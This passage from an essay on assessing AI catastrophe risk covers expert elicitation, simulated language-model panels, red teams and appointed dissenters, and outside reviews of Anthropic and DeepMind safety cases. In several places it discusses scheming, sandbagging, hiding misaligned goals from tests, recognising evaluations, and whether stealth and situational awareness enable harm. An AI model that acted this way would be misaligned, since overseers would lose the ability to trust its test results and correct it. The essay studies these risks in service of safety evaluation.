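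In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA against real outcomes. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it revealed when people had understood a question differently. But no comparison group used another method, and people know much more about how reefs change from year to year than about how an AI catastrophe might begin.

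### Giving more weight to experts with a good record

IDEA normally gives every expert's estimate equal weight. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers if she is well calibrated.

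Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the method scores the result. Let *N* be the number of questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in each bin, and *p* the share that should have. The relative entropy *I* measures the gap between them:

I = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p), summed over the four bins

calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I

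A good score is therefore close to 1. A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do so badly by chance. Two experts who answer ten questions might get these results:

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

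The overconfident expert gave ranges that should have contained nine answers in ten, but they contained only two.

An expert could get good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness. A similar formula compares her ranges with an even spread of probability over all plausible values. If those values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04. Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her informativeness score. If the overconfident expert in the table always gave the narrow ranges and the cautious expert the wide ones, the overconfident expert would be about 31 times as informative, but the cautious expert would still get roughly 5,000 times as much weight.

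Cooke's method weights each expert by calibration multiplied by informativeness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes 45 comparisons by Cooke and Goossens, in which the method beat equal weights 44 times, and in 27 it also beat the single best expert. Its advantage over equal weights is probably smaller than this suggests. The comparisons scored the combined forecasts with the same formula that sets the weights, which may have favoured the method, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

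The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. If their answers share a cause, one surprise can make an expert wrong about many at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Questions about AI test scores would also be correlated with one another. A simple correction replaces the number of questions with the number of independent questions they are worth. If the overconfident expert's ten questions are worth five, her score rises from 0.000005 to about 0.0035. That is still poor, but it is more than 600 times as high, and the method uses the score as a weight. Adding questions may not help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25,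 any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

### Nine experts on AI-assisted ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied IDEA to AI risk in December 2025. The project, led by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and used the same basic formula for each:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

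The researchers first used incident data and expert review to estimate the damage without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given task in a public cybersecurity test. Unlike a capability threshold, this method estimates how much harm would follow.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

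The answers showed how hard the task was. One expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew of the disagreement. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80. Some experts evidently took little account of the disagreement, though they may have been right and the group wrong.

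Unlike Cooke's method, the calculation gave all nine experts equal weight. Breaking the risk into factors makes the reasoning easier to inspect, and unrelated errors partly cancel, but a shared bias compounds when the factors are multiplied. If the experts overestimate each of the four factors by 50 per cent, the estimated damage will be about five times the true value (1.5⁴).

For the other eight attacks, the researchers used five simulated experts, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background in its instructions. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware attack that both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the human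 panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's, and nobody knows which was more accurate.

In seven of the nine models, AI available in late 2025 increased the risk. The other two showed a decrease, which may be partly an artefact of using simulated experts. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original data, which can lower an average that depends on rare, very costly attacks. For example, if 99 attacks in 100 cost $100,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is $199,000. Leaving out the rare attack roughly halves it, to $100,000. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right, but the models are still useful for finding which assumptions matter most.

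### Language models as a panel

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They gave five simulated experts the scores of several AI agents on a cybersecurity test, described another agent, and asked what it had scored. With two leading models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three tests. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

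The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. They also relied heavily on knowing which AI agent they were assessing, and their predictions were little better than noise without the names. On one of the tests, the biggest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. A developer faces the same situation when its newest model surpasses all earlier ones.

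Simulated experts disagreed less after discussion, but it is unclear whether they became more accurate. Experts based on the same AI model differed by an average of 2.4 points before the discussion and 0.5 afterwards. The gap between different AI models narrowed only slightly, from 4.8 points to 4.4. An organisation that used only one model could easily mistake close agreement for confidence, when much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model.

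Simulated panels have the practical advantage that researchers can inspect and repeat them cheaply. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, both panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. According to the instructions, 30 per cent of victims paid, and those who paid gave $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most simulated experts had started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who paid. A human panel might have needed another meeting to find this misunderstanding. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median.

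The simulated panels' estimate of how much ice sheets would contribute to sea level in 2050 under high warming was about half the human estimate. For 2300, the two AI models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The models agreed best with people on questions close to what is already known, where a new estimate adds the least information.

### Known questions and unprecedented harms

Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question being studied. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future changes. Brexit was unusual, but an expert who understood past price changes would probably still have an advantage.

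This is much less clear for AI. Weights based on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AI test scores would have favoured experts over superforecasters, although superforecasters were closer to the result of the laboratory trial. The two studies involved different people, so the comparison is only a reason for caution. But both questions concerned AI over a few years, and they resemble each other more than either resembles a question about an unprecedented catastrophe.

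Jackson and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular, because nobody can show that a catastrophe model is accurate without the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. Simulated experts add another difficulty, because an organisation would be using language models to judge the danger of language models. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and give answers that suit its own aims. Human and simulated panels could also agree on the same mistake, since the models learned from what people wrote.

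Some errors can also affect every estimate at once. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper notes that the calculations assume that tests accurately measure what a model can do. If testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the estimates that depend on those tests will be too low. Weighting the experts better can't correct this, because they all start from the same wrong score.

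The best available check is to predict the results of experiments before running them. Murray and colleagues propose registering forecasts of how much AI will help people in controlled trials of cyber skills. For example, the laboratory trial with novices showed that a risk model using the median forecast for people with AI would have been wrong by a factor of five at the step the trial tested.

Trials can test only some of the steps in a risk model. Researchers can recruit beginners, but they can't ask a national intelligence service to attack real targets with and without AI. Even a model with accurate figures for every step could leave out a route to disaster. Murray and colleagues accept that their approach favours familiar kinds of attack and can't handle threats that nobody has thought of.

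## Red teams and appointed dissenters

An organisation can appoint a group to look for what its experts have missed. Such a group is called a red team, after the name armies give the side that plays the enemy in an exercise.

The term "red team" now covers three jobs. Some red teams attack a system, for example by trying to get dangerous help from an AI model. Some attack a plan, by working out how an enemy or bad luck could make it fail. Others attack a conclusion, by asking whether the evidence supports it.

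A developer can attack its models thoroughly and still misjudge their risk. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts. The people who write the risk report decide whether a 6 per cent failure rate is compatible with a rating of "very low", and the testers may have no say. Someone who challenges the rating will ask why the writers thought the 12 failures didn't matter, and whether the testers had enough time to find more. Bias usually enters through choices like these, so challenging conclusions is the most direct way to expose it.

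### Israel after 1973

The Catholic Church appointed a dissenter, the devil's advocate, to argue against making a candidate a saint. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the post to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century.

Israel gave its military intelligence service a similar function after Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in October 1973. Israeli analysts had seen the troops gathering but believed Egypt wouldn't start a war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. In November the government set up a commission under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. According to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Agranat Committee*, the commission had to examine both the intelligence available before the war and how analysts had interpreted it.

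According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, the commission found that national leaders had received only military intelligence's assessment. It wanted the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to produce their own. Military intelligence also gained a Review Department, known as "Ipcha Mistabra" (Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely"), whose job was to argue against the prevailing view.

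Leaders have some reason to discount objections from a person whose job is to disagree. Suppose one assessment in ten is seriously wrong, and an analyst who can choose when to object does so for 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and 15 per cent of the sound ones. When she objects, the chance that the assessment is wrong rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If a reviewer has to object every time, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Leaders then learn nothing from the objection unless they study the argument behind it, which they may be too busy to do.

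The Review Department had existed for decades when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. The military published a review of the failure in February 2025, and the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) describes a continuing debate about who should warn the country. The failure shows that a permanent office for dissent can't be relied on to stop a shared mistake. But one failure doesn't prove the department useless, because outsiders can't count the mistakes it corrected.

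The original diagnosis of the 1973 intelligence failure may also have been incomplete. Oren writes in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that memoirs and declassified documents have reopened the question of whether intelligence officials or politicians were to blame. If politicians had enough warning and chose not to act on it, a devil's advocate among the analysts would have changed little.

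### The CIA and a disputed war game

After the war, William Colby, who directed the CIA in 1973, proposed a similar way of challenging American assessments. According to Marchio, officials never created a unit for it or issued a directive requiring it. Lessons from the attempt still helped lead to the Red Cell, which the CIA's director set up after the September 2001 attacks.

The Red Cell was a small group that wrote short papers offering unconventional views. It told readers that the papers were meant to provoke thought. This gave the writers freedom to speculate, but it also gave readers an easy excuse to ignore papers they disliked. Most of the papers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often they changed a decision.

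Sponsors can also limit a red team after it has begun to succeed. In the summer of 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge to try out new ways of fighting. The war game cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side couldn't intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

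The organisers restored the ships and continued. They told the red team to reveal some of its air defences and to let certain aircraft through. Van Riper gave up command partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the result. Senior officers denied this, and they had a reasonable case for restarting, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise their part and stopping early would have wasted most of the exercise. But the command acknowledged in its own report, made public years later, that the limits on the red team had eventually ensured an American victory.

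Restarting the game made sense as training, but the second result was poor evidence that the new methods worked. A sponsor who replays a game only after losing makes the same mistake as a developer who repeats only the tests with alarming results. An AI company could make this mistake less visibly by declaring an attack out of scope after a red team has succeeded with it.

### Experiments on appointed dissent

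Researchers have tested appointed dissent mainly by giving people business or legal problems to discuss. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposed plan without having to suggest another. In dialectical inquiry, someone draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both.

The management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of many such experiments. His first analysis, *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989), addressed a dispute about the merits of the two methods. A year later he summarised the research on devil's advocacy and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

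Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that both methods had improved on approaches that relied on expert advice without any conflict. This is a fairly low standard of comparison. The result suggests that hearing a criticism is better than hearing only a recommendation, but a second expert with an independent opinion might have helped just as much.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. Every group used one of the two methods, so the study can't show whether either was worth the extra effort.

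The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters that a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third person, called B, did one of three things:

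- agreed with everyone else;
- argued for high compensation and appeared to believe it;
- argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

The dissenter made identical arguments whether sincere or playing devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from repetitions of what others had written. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent was better at prompting them to consider other possibilities.

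People may discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what the advocate really thinks. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this explanation. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, others knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and the rest didn't know. Measured by the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed, a sincere dissenter produced better results than any of the devil's advocates, including the one who believed the assigned position. So even a genuine sceptic may lose influence when a manager tells the group that the sceptic is playing a role.

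In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested that people think harder when they face someone who really disagrees with them, and that they can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one challenger can free others to think differently even when the challenger is wrong.

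These results are compatible with Schwenk's, since he found that a devil's advocate was better than none and Nemeth found that a sincere dissenter was better than a devil's advocate. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured thinking and proposed solutions, not whether a group reaches the right answer. They also deliberately kept the arguments identical, whereas a real red team can investigate and bring new facts. If it finds an arithmetic error in a risk report, the finding is correct whether or not the person who made it is sincere.

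Institutions should probably recruit people who already have doubts. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. But when De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams, those with more conflict about their tasks tended to perform worse, perhaps partly because teams that are already failing have more to argue about.

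### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is a permanent internal group that challenges conclusions. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader connects its work with a requirement for internal review in the company's voluntary safety policy. The team's review of a pilot risk report in 2025 is an example of this work.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the report as practice for a kind of argument that Anthropic's rules would require for more capable models. The authors concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. They relied on three main claims about the model:

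- it was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work;
- it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks;
- it probably had no dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic (2025) let the team read the whole report, including passages it removed from the public version, and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. One of the report's authors explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had the same information as the authors. They checked the facts, analysed many of the results for themselves and wrote a critique. The team had also written a separate document, which Anthropic didn't publish with the report, about the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't reached a more dangerous level of autonomy.

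The reviewers disputed some of the report's framing and doubted parts of its argument and evidence, but they agreed with the risk rating. Bowman and colleagues revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and Anthropic changed some of its training practices. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the internal team, because METR was reviewing the report at the same time. Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every objection, and they thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

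The team clearly did more than approve the draft, but its agreement is only modest evidence that it would stop a bad one. In *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an outside commentator found the conclusion unsurprising and described making such arguments for current models as "playing on easy mode". There is no publicly known case of the team rejecting the company's rating.

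Suppose 20 per cent of draft reports reach the wrong conclusion, and a red team endorses 90 per cent of the sound drafts. If it also endorses 60 per cent of the wrong ones, its endorsement reduces the chance that a draft is wrong only from 20 to 14 per cent. If it endorses 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Readers can't tell from one endorsement which kind of team gave it.

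Reviewers who have the same information as the authors can also share their misunderstandings. The commentator quotes Anthropic's admission that METR's questions first exposed a miscommunication inside the company about whether training might discourage a model from revealing harmful reasoning. The two reviews were also not fully separate, since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR received a draft of the internal one. This probably helped METR find problems faster, but it makes the agreement between the reviews less informative than agreement between two fingerprint examiners who work blind.

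Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. The stress-testing team reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) again received a draft of the team's review. Anthropic also gave the team the passages removed from its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, the company rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

### Who chooses the questions

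Other red teams at AI developers usually attack systems. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in early summer 2025. Each ran its in-house tests with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings. Neither company could therefore keep awkward subjects out of the tests of its own models. But neither examined the other's argument that its models were safe enough to release.

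| Reviewer | Target | Who chose the questions | Who decided what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing team, 2025 | A draft risk report | Anthropic set the task, and the team did its own analysis | The report's authors and Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each other's public models | The company doing the testing | The company that made the model |
| A Claude model, August 2026 | A draft risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic |

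The internal group at OpenAI that recommends safeguards has a different purpose from a red team or an appointed dissenter. A group that has to recommend a course of action can't concentrate on attacking one, and it may become attached to its own recommendation.

In all three reviews, the criticised organisation decided how to respond to the findings. Someone else could at least decide when to request a review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could request an external review of the August report but had not.

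### What a red team needs to change a decision

Even a red team that is right may change nothing unless it has access to the evidence, enough time before the decision, a senior person to report to, a written reply to each finding, and protection for its members. If each of these conditions held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time.

Reviewers who see only a finished draft may spot contradictions, but they can't easily tell what it omits. Anthropic's stress-testing team could do its own analysis because it saw the underlying evidence. But wide access is also dangerous. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A developer can reduce this danger by vetting the people it lets in, whereas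 simply showing them less evidence will weaken the review.

Timing was the main weakness of the 2025 pilot. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May but didn't send its main draft for review until 20 August, and it finished the report on 26 October. Its edits between those dates were mainly meant to describe existing conditions more clearly, rather than to add safeguards. By the time it finished, Anthropic had also released the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the report didn't cover. The delay was acceptable for a practice exercise, since no release depended on the report.

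In 2026, Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, and METR dated its review 12 March, about five weeks after the launch. A review that arrives after a launch can still improve the next report, but to change the launch decision, the reviewers would have to persuade the company to withdraw a product that customers are already using, which is much harder than persuading it to wait.

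The findings also have to reach someone who can change the decision. If reviewers report to the manager whose team wrote the draft, the manager can correct the wording and leave the rating unchanged. At Anthropic, the two people who give final approval ought to read the critique in the reviewers' own words. Seniority isn't enough if the recipient wants a particular result. Van Riper could complain to senior officers, but their command had designed both the exercise and the ideas it was testing.

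A written reply makes it harder to forget a finding. The pilot report listed some possible improvements in an appendix but didn't answer the internal critique point by point. METR did count the issues in its own review, which fell from 23 in an earlier version to 12 in the final one, although some of the 12 were new. A company can make such counts look better by fixing the easy problems. If it resolves 20 of 21 findings, it can report that 95 per cent are resolved, even when the remaining one would have changed the risk rating. Replies should therefore record how serious each finding is, whether the company accepts it, and who will act on it by what date.

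Protection is the hardest condition to check, because if a reviewer softens a criticism before writing it down, there is no record of the original. Members of an internal team depend on the company for their pay and may later want to work for the people they criticise. Appointed dissent has an advantage here that Nemeth's experiments couldn't measure, because a real employee may speak up only if disagreeing is part of the job. The sincere dissenter in her experiments was a set of prepared messages, so nobody risked a career by disagreeing. A company can help by having someone outside the drafting team decide reviewers' pay and promotion. It can also let reviewers attach a signed dissent to the final report, although a reviewer who fears for her job probably won't sign one.

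## How an outside review tests a safety argument

Anthropic's stress-testing team works for the company whose conclusions it criticises. Outside reviewers have less to lose by rejecting a conclusion, but they usually know less about the model. They can find out more if the developer has written down its reasoning clearly enough for them to check.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power already use safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to write them. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate. The work has roughly seven steps:

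1. Fix the exact claim and the decision it supports.
2. Define the harm.
3. List what the argument assumes about the system and its surroundings.
4. Draw up routes to harm independently of the developer.
5. Search each step of the argument for defeaters.
6. Weigh the evidence.
7. State how much doubt remains.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review in which six people examined a safety case that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, and the group's work came to roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

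The safety case was about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows and can use facts about itself and its setting. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

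The reviewers praised this approach because it doesn't require proving that a model has good goals, which is much harder. They also thought the tests were thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the paper unusually open about how its own argument might fail. This openness gave them more to check, which partly explains why they found so much to criticise.

### What exactly is the claim?

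Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. The model card, which summarises the model's properties and test results, cited the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which made their verdict harsher than it would have been for a research paper. DeepMind could fairly object if it intended the paper only as research.

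DeepMind also stated its main claim in two ways. In the diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text was more cautious and mostly discussed harm through scheming. Only the diagram's version covers a misaligned model that causes a disaster without hiding anything, so two reviewers who agreed on every fact could still reach opposite verdicts if they judged different versions.

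DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm. In another paper, the company had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a testable definition, so they chose a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This threshold is probably lower than the one DeepMind had in mind, which makes the claim easier to refute.

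It was also unclear which system the claim covered. The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitoring software and the people who approve the model's work, but DeepMind had mainly tested the language model. It did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The argument was that the model was safe because it lacked planning and situational awareness. DeepMind expected this argument to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but it was presumably working to improve both abilities, since they also make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what new behaviour would invalidate it.

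### Routes to harm that need no stealth

A reviewer can list separate routes to harm and check whether each one needs the abilities that the developer says are missing. Barrett and colleagues found several that don't. For example, a coding assistant could shut down a service that hospitals rely on without deceiving anyone, if an engineer gave it too much access and a colleague approved a faulty change.

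They paid most attention to the premise that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled people. DeepMind based it on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If that were true, an AI system under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding its actions. The reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed, and two stood out:

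- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Neither disaster required skilled deception. In each case, one bad change got past the company's normal controls.

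The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim about human oversight as DeepMind worded it, at least under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both failures were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. Still, if an honest mistake can get past a company's checks, a deliberate change that looks like one might too.

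The reviewers also mentioned Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. This is the closest of the three cases to scheming. It is also the easiest for DeepMind to answer, because the trader did need some skill at concealment.

In its diagram, DeepMind described the evidence for its claim about oversight as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserted that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, and applied the same reasoning to AI. The analogy works only if companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees, and if the two are alike in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had listed reasons for doubt, such as that AI works much faster than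 people. The diagram made the claim look far better supported than it was.

### Defeaters and the weight of evidence

Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already raised ten of them. DeepMind considered its own defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

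Barrett and colleagues argued that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a safety case has unanswered defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument. This rule is so strict that probably no current safety case for a leading AI model would satisfy it. A developer could more realistically list the doubts it can't resolve, estimate how much each adds to the risk, and name the person who accepted that risk.

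Some defeaters matter much more than others. Tests might make a reviewer 90 per cent sure that a model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, with independent errors. If severe harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model could cause it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If either ability is enough, the chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. The premise about what harm requires therefore makes a nineteenfold difference, even with the same test results. This is why the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, not just one.

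To weigh a test result, a reviewer asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

A safety argument might claim that a model lacks situational awareness. A model without it might fail a given test 95 per cent of the time, while a model with it might still fail 60 per cent, perhaps because it uses the tools badly. Each failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 1.6, and eleven independent failures would turn even odds into about 157 to 1.

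DeepMind had 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked for much the same behaviour. Barrett and colleagues judged that the set contained only about three distinct tests. If a model failed all three, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that it has the ability.

The reviewers didn't publish such numbers, because they thought the inputs were too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably perform the tasks in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind also acknowledged that the model might have deliberately underperformed, but hadn't ruled this out.

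Better tests would have helped only up to a point. The reviewers noted that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion when a failure could be catastrophic. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers therefore also wanted evidence about the company, such as how it controls updates and who has the authority to stop a deployment.

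### What the reviewers could conclude

Barrett and colleagues found important gaps in the argument, but these gaps don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural wish to confirm their own conclusion. People who look for faults will find some in any argument, so the number they find isn't very informative. It matters more whether correcting the faults would change the decision, but the reviewers couldn't answer this because they didn't know whether a decision had been made.

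Each member of the review team first read the paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes covered many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail, and the more experienced members noticed more. If the team had been in closer contact with the people who wrote the safety case, it could have returned it at that stage and asked for the missing information. Because AI companies release models quickly, a few days of separate reading by several experienced people might be more useful to them than a full review that arrives too late.

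### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models. For the October 2025 review of the pilot report, METR saw the unredacted text, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability. METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

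The checklist helped expose the misunderstanding about training described in the previous section. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, and pressure to make it look harmless could hide those signs. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

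METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very low, but it had three significant objections to the final report. It thought the model might hide misaligned goals without writing down a plan to do so, and might recognise a test without mentioning it. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that certain kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. It gave these objections less weight because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

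METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, gives separate ratings for the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed with each claim. Anthropic based its argument on four general claims. METR agreed with three and was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

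This isn't necessarily inconsistent. For example, there might be a 5 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 50 per cent chance that it could hide them, and a 2 per cent chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 0.05 per cent. Even if the model could certainly hide its goals, the risk would only double, to 0.1 per cent, so the rating depends mainly on the other two estimates.

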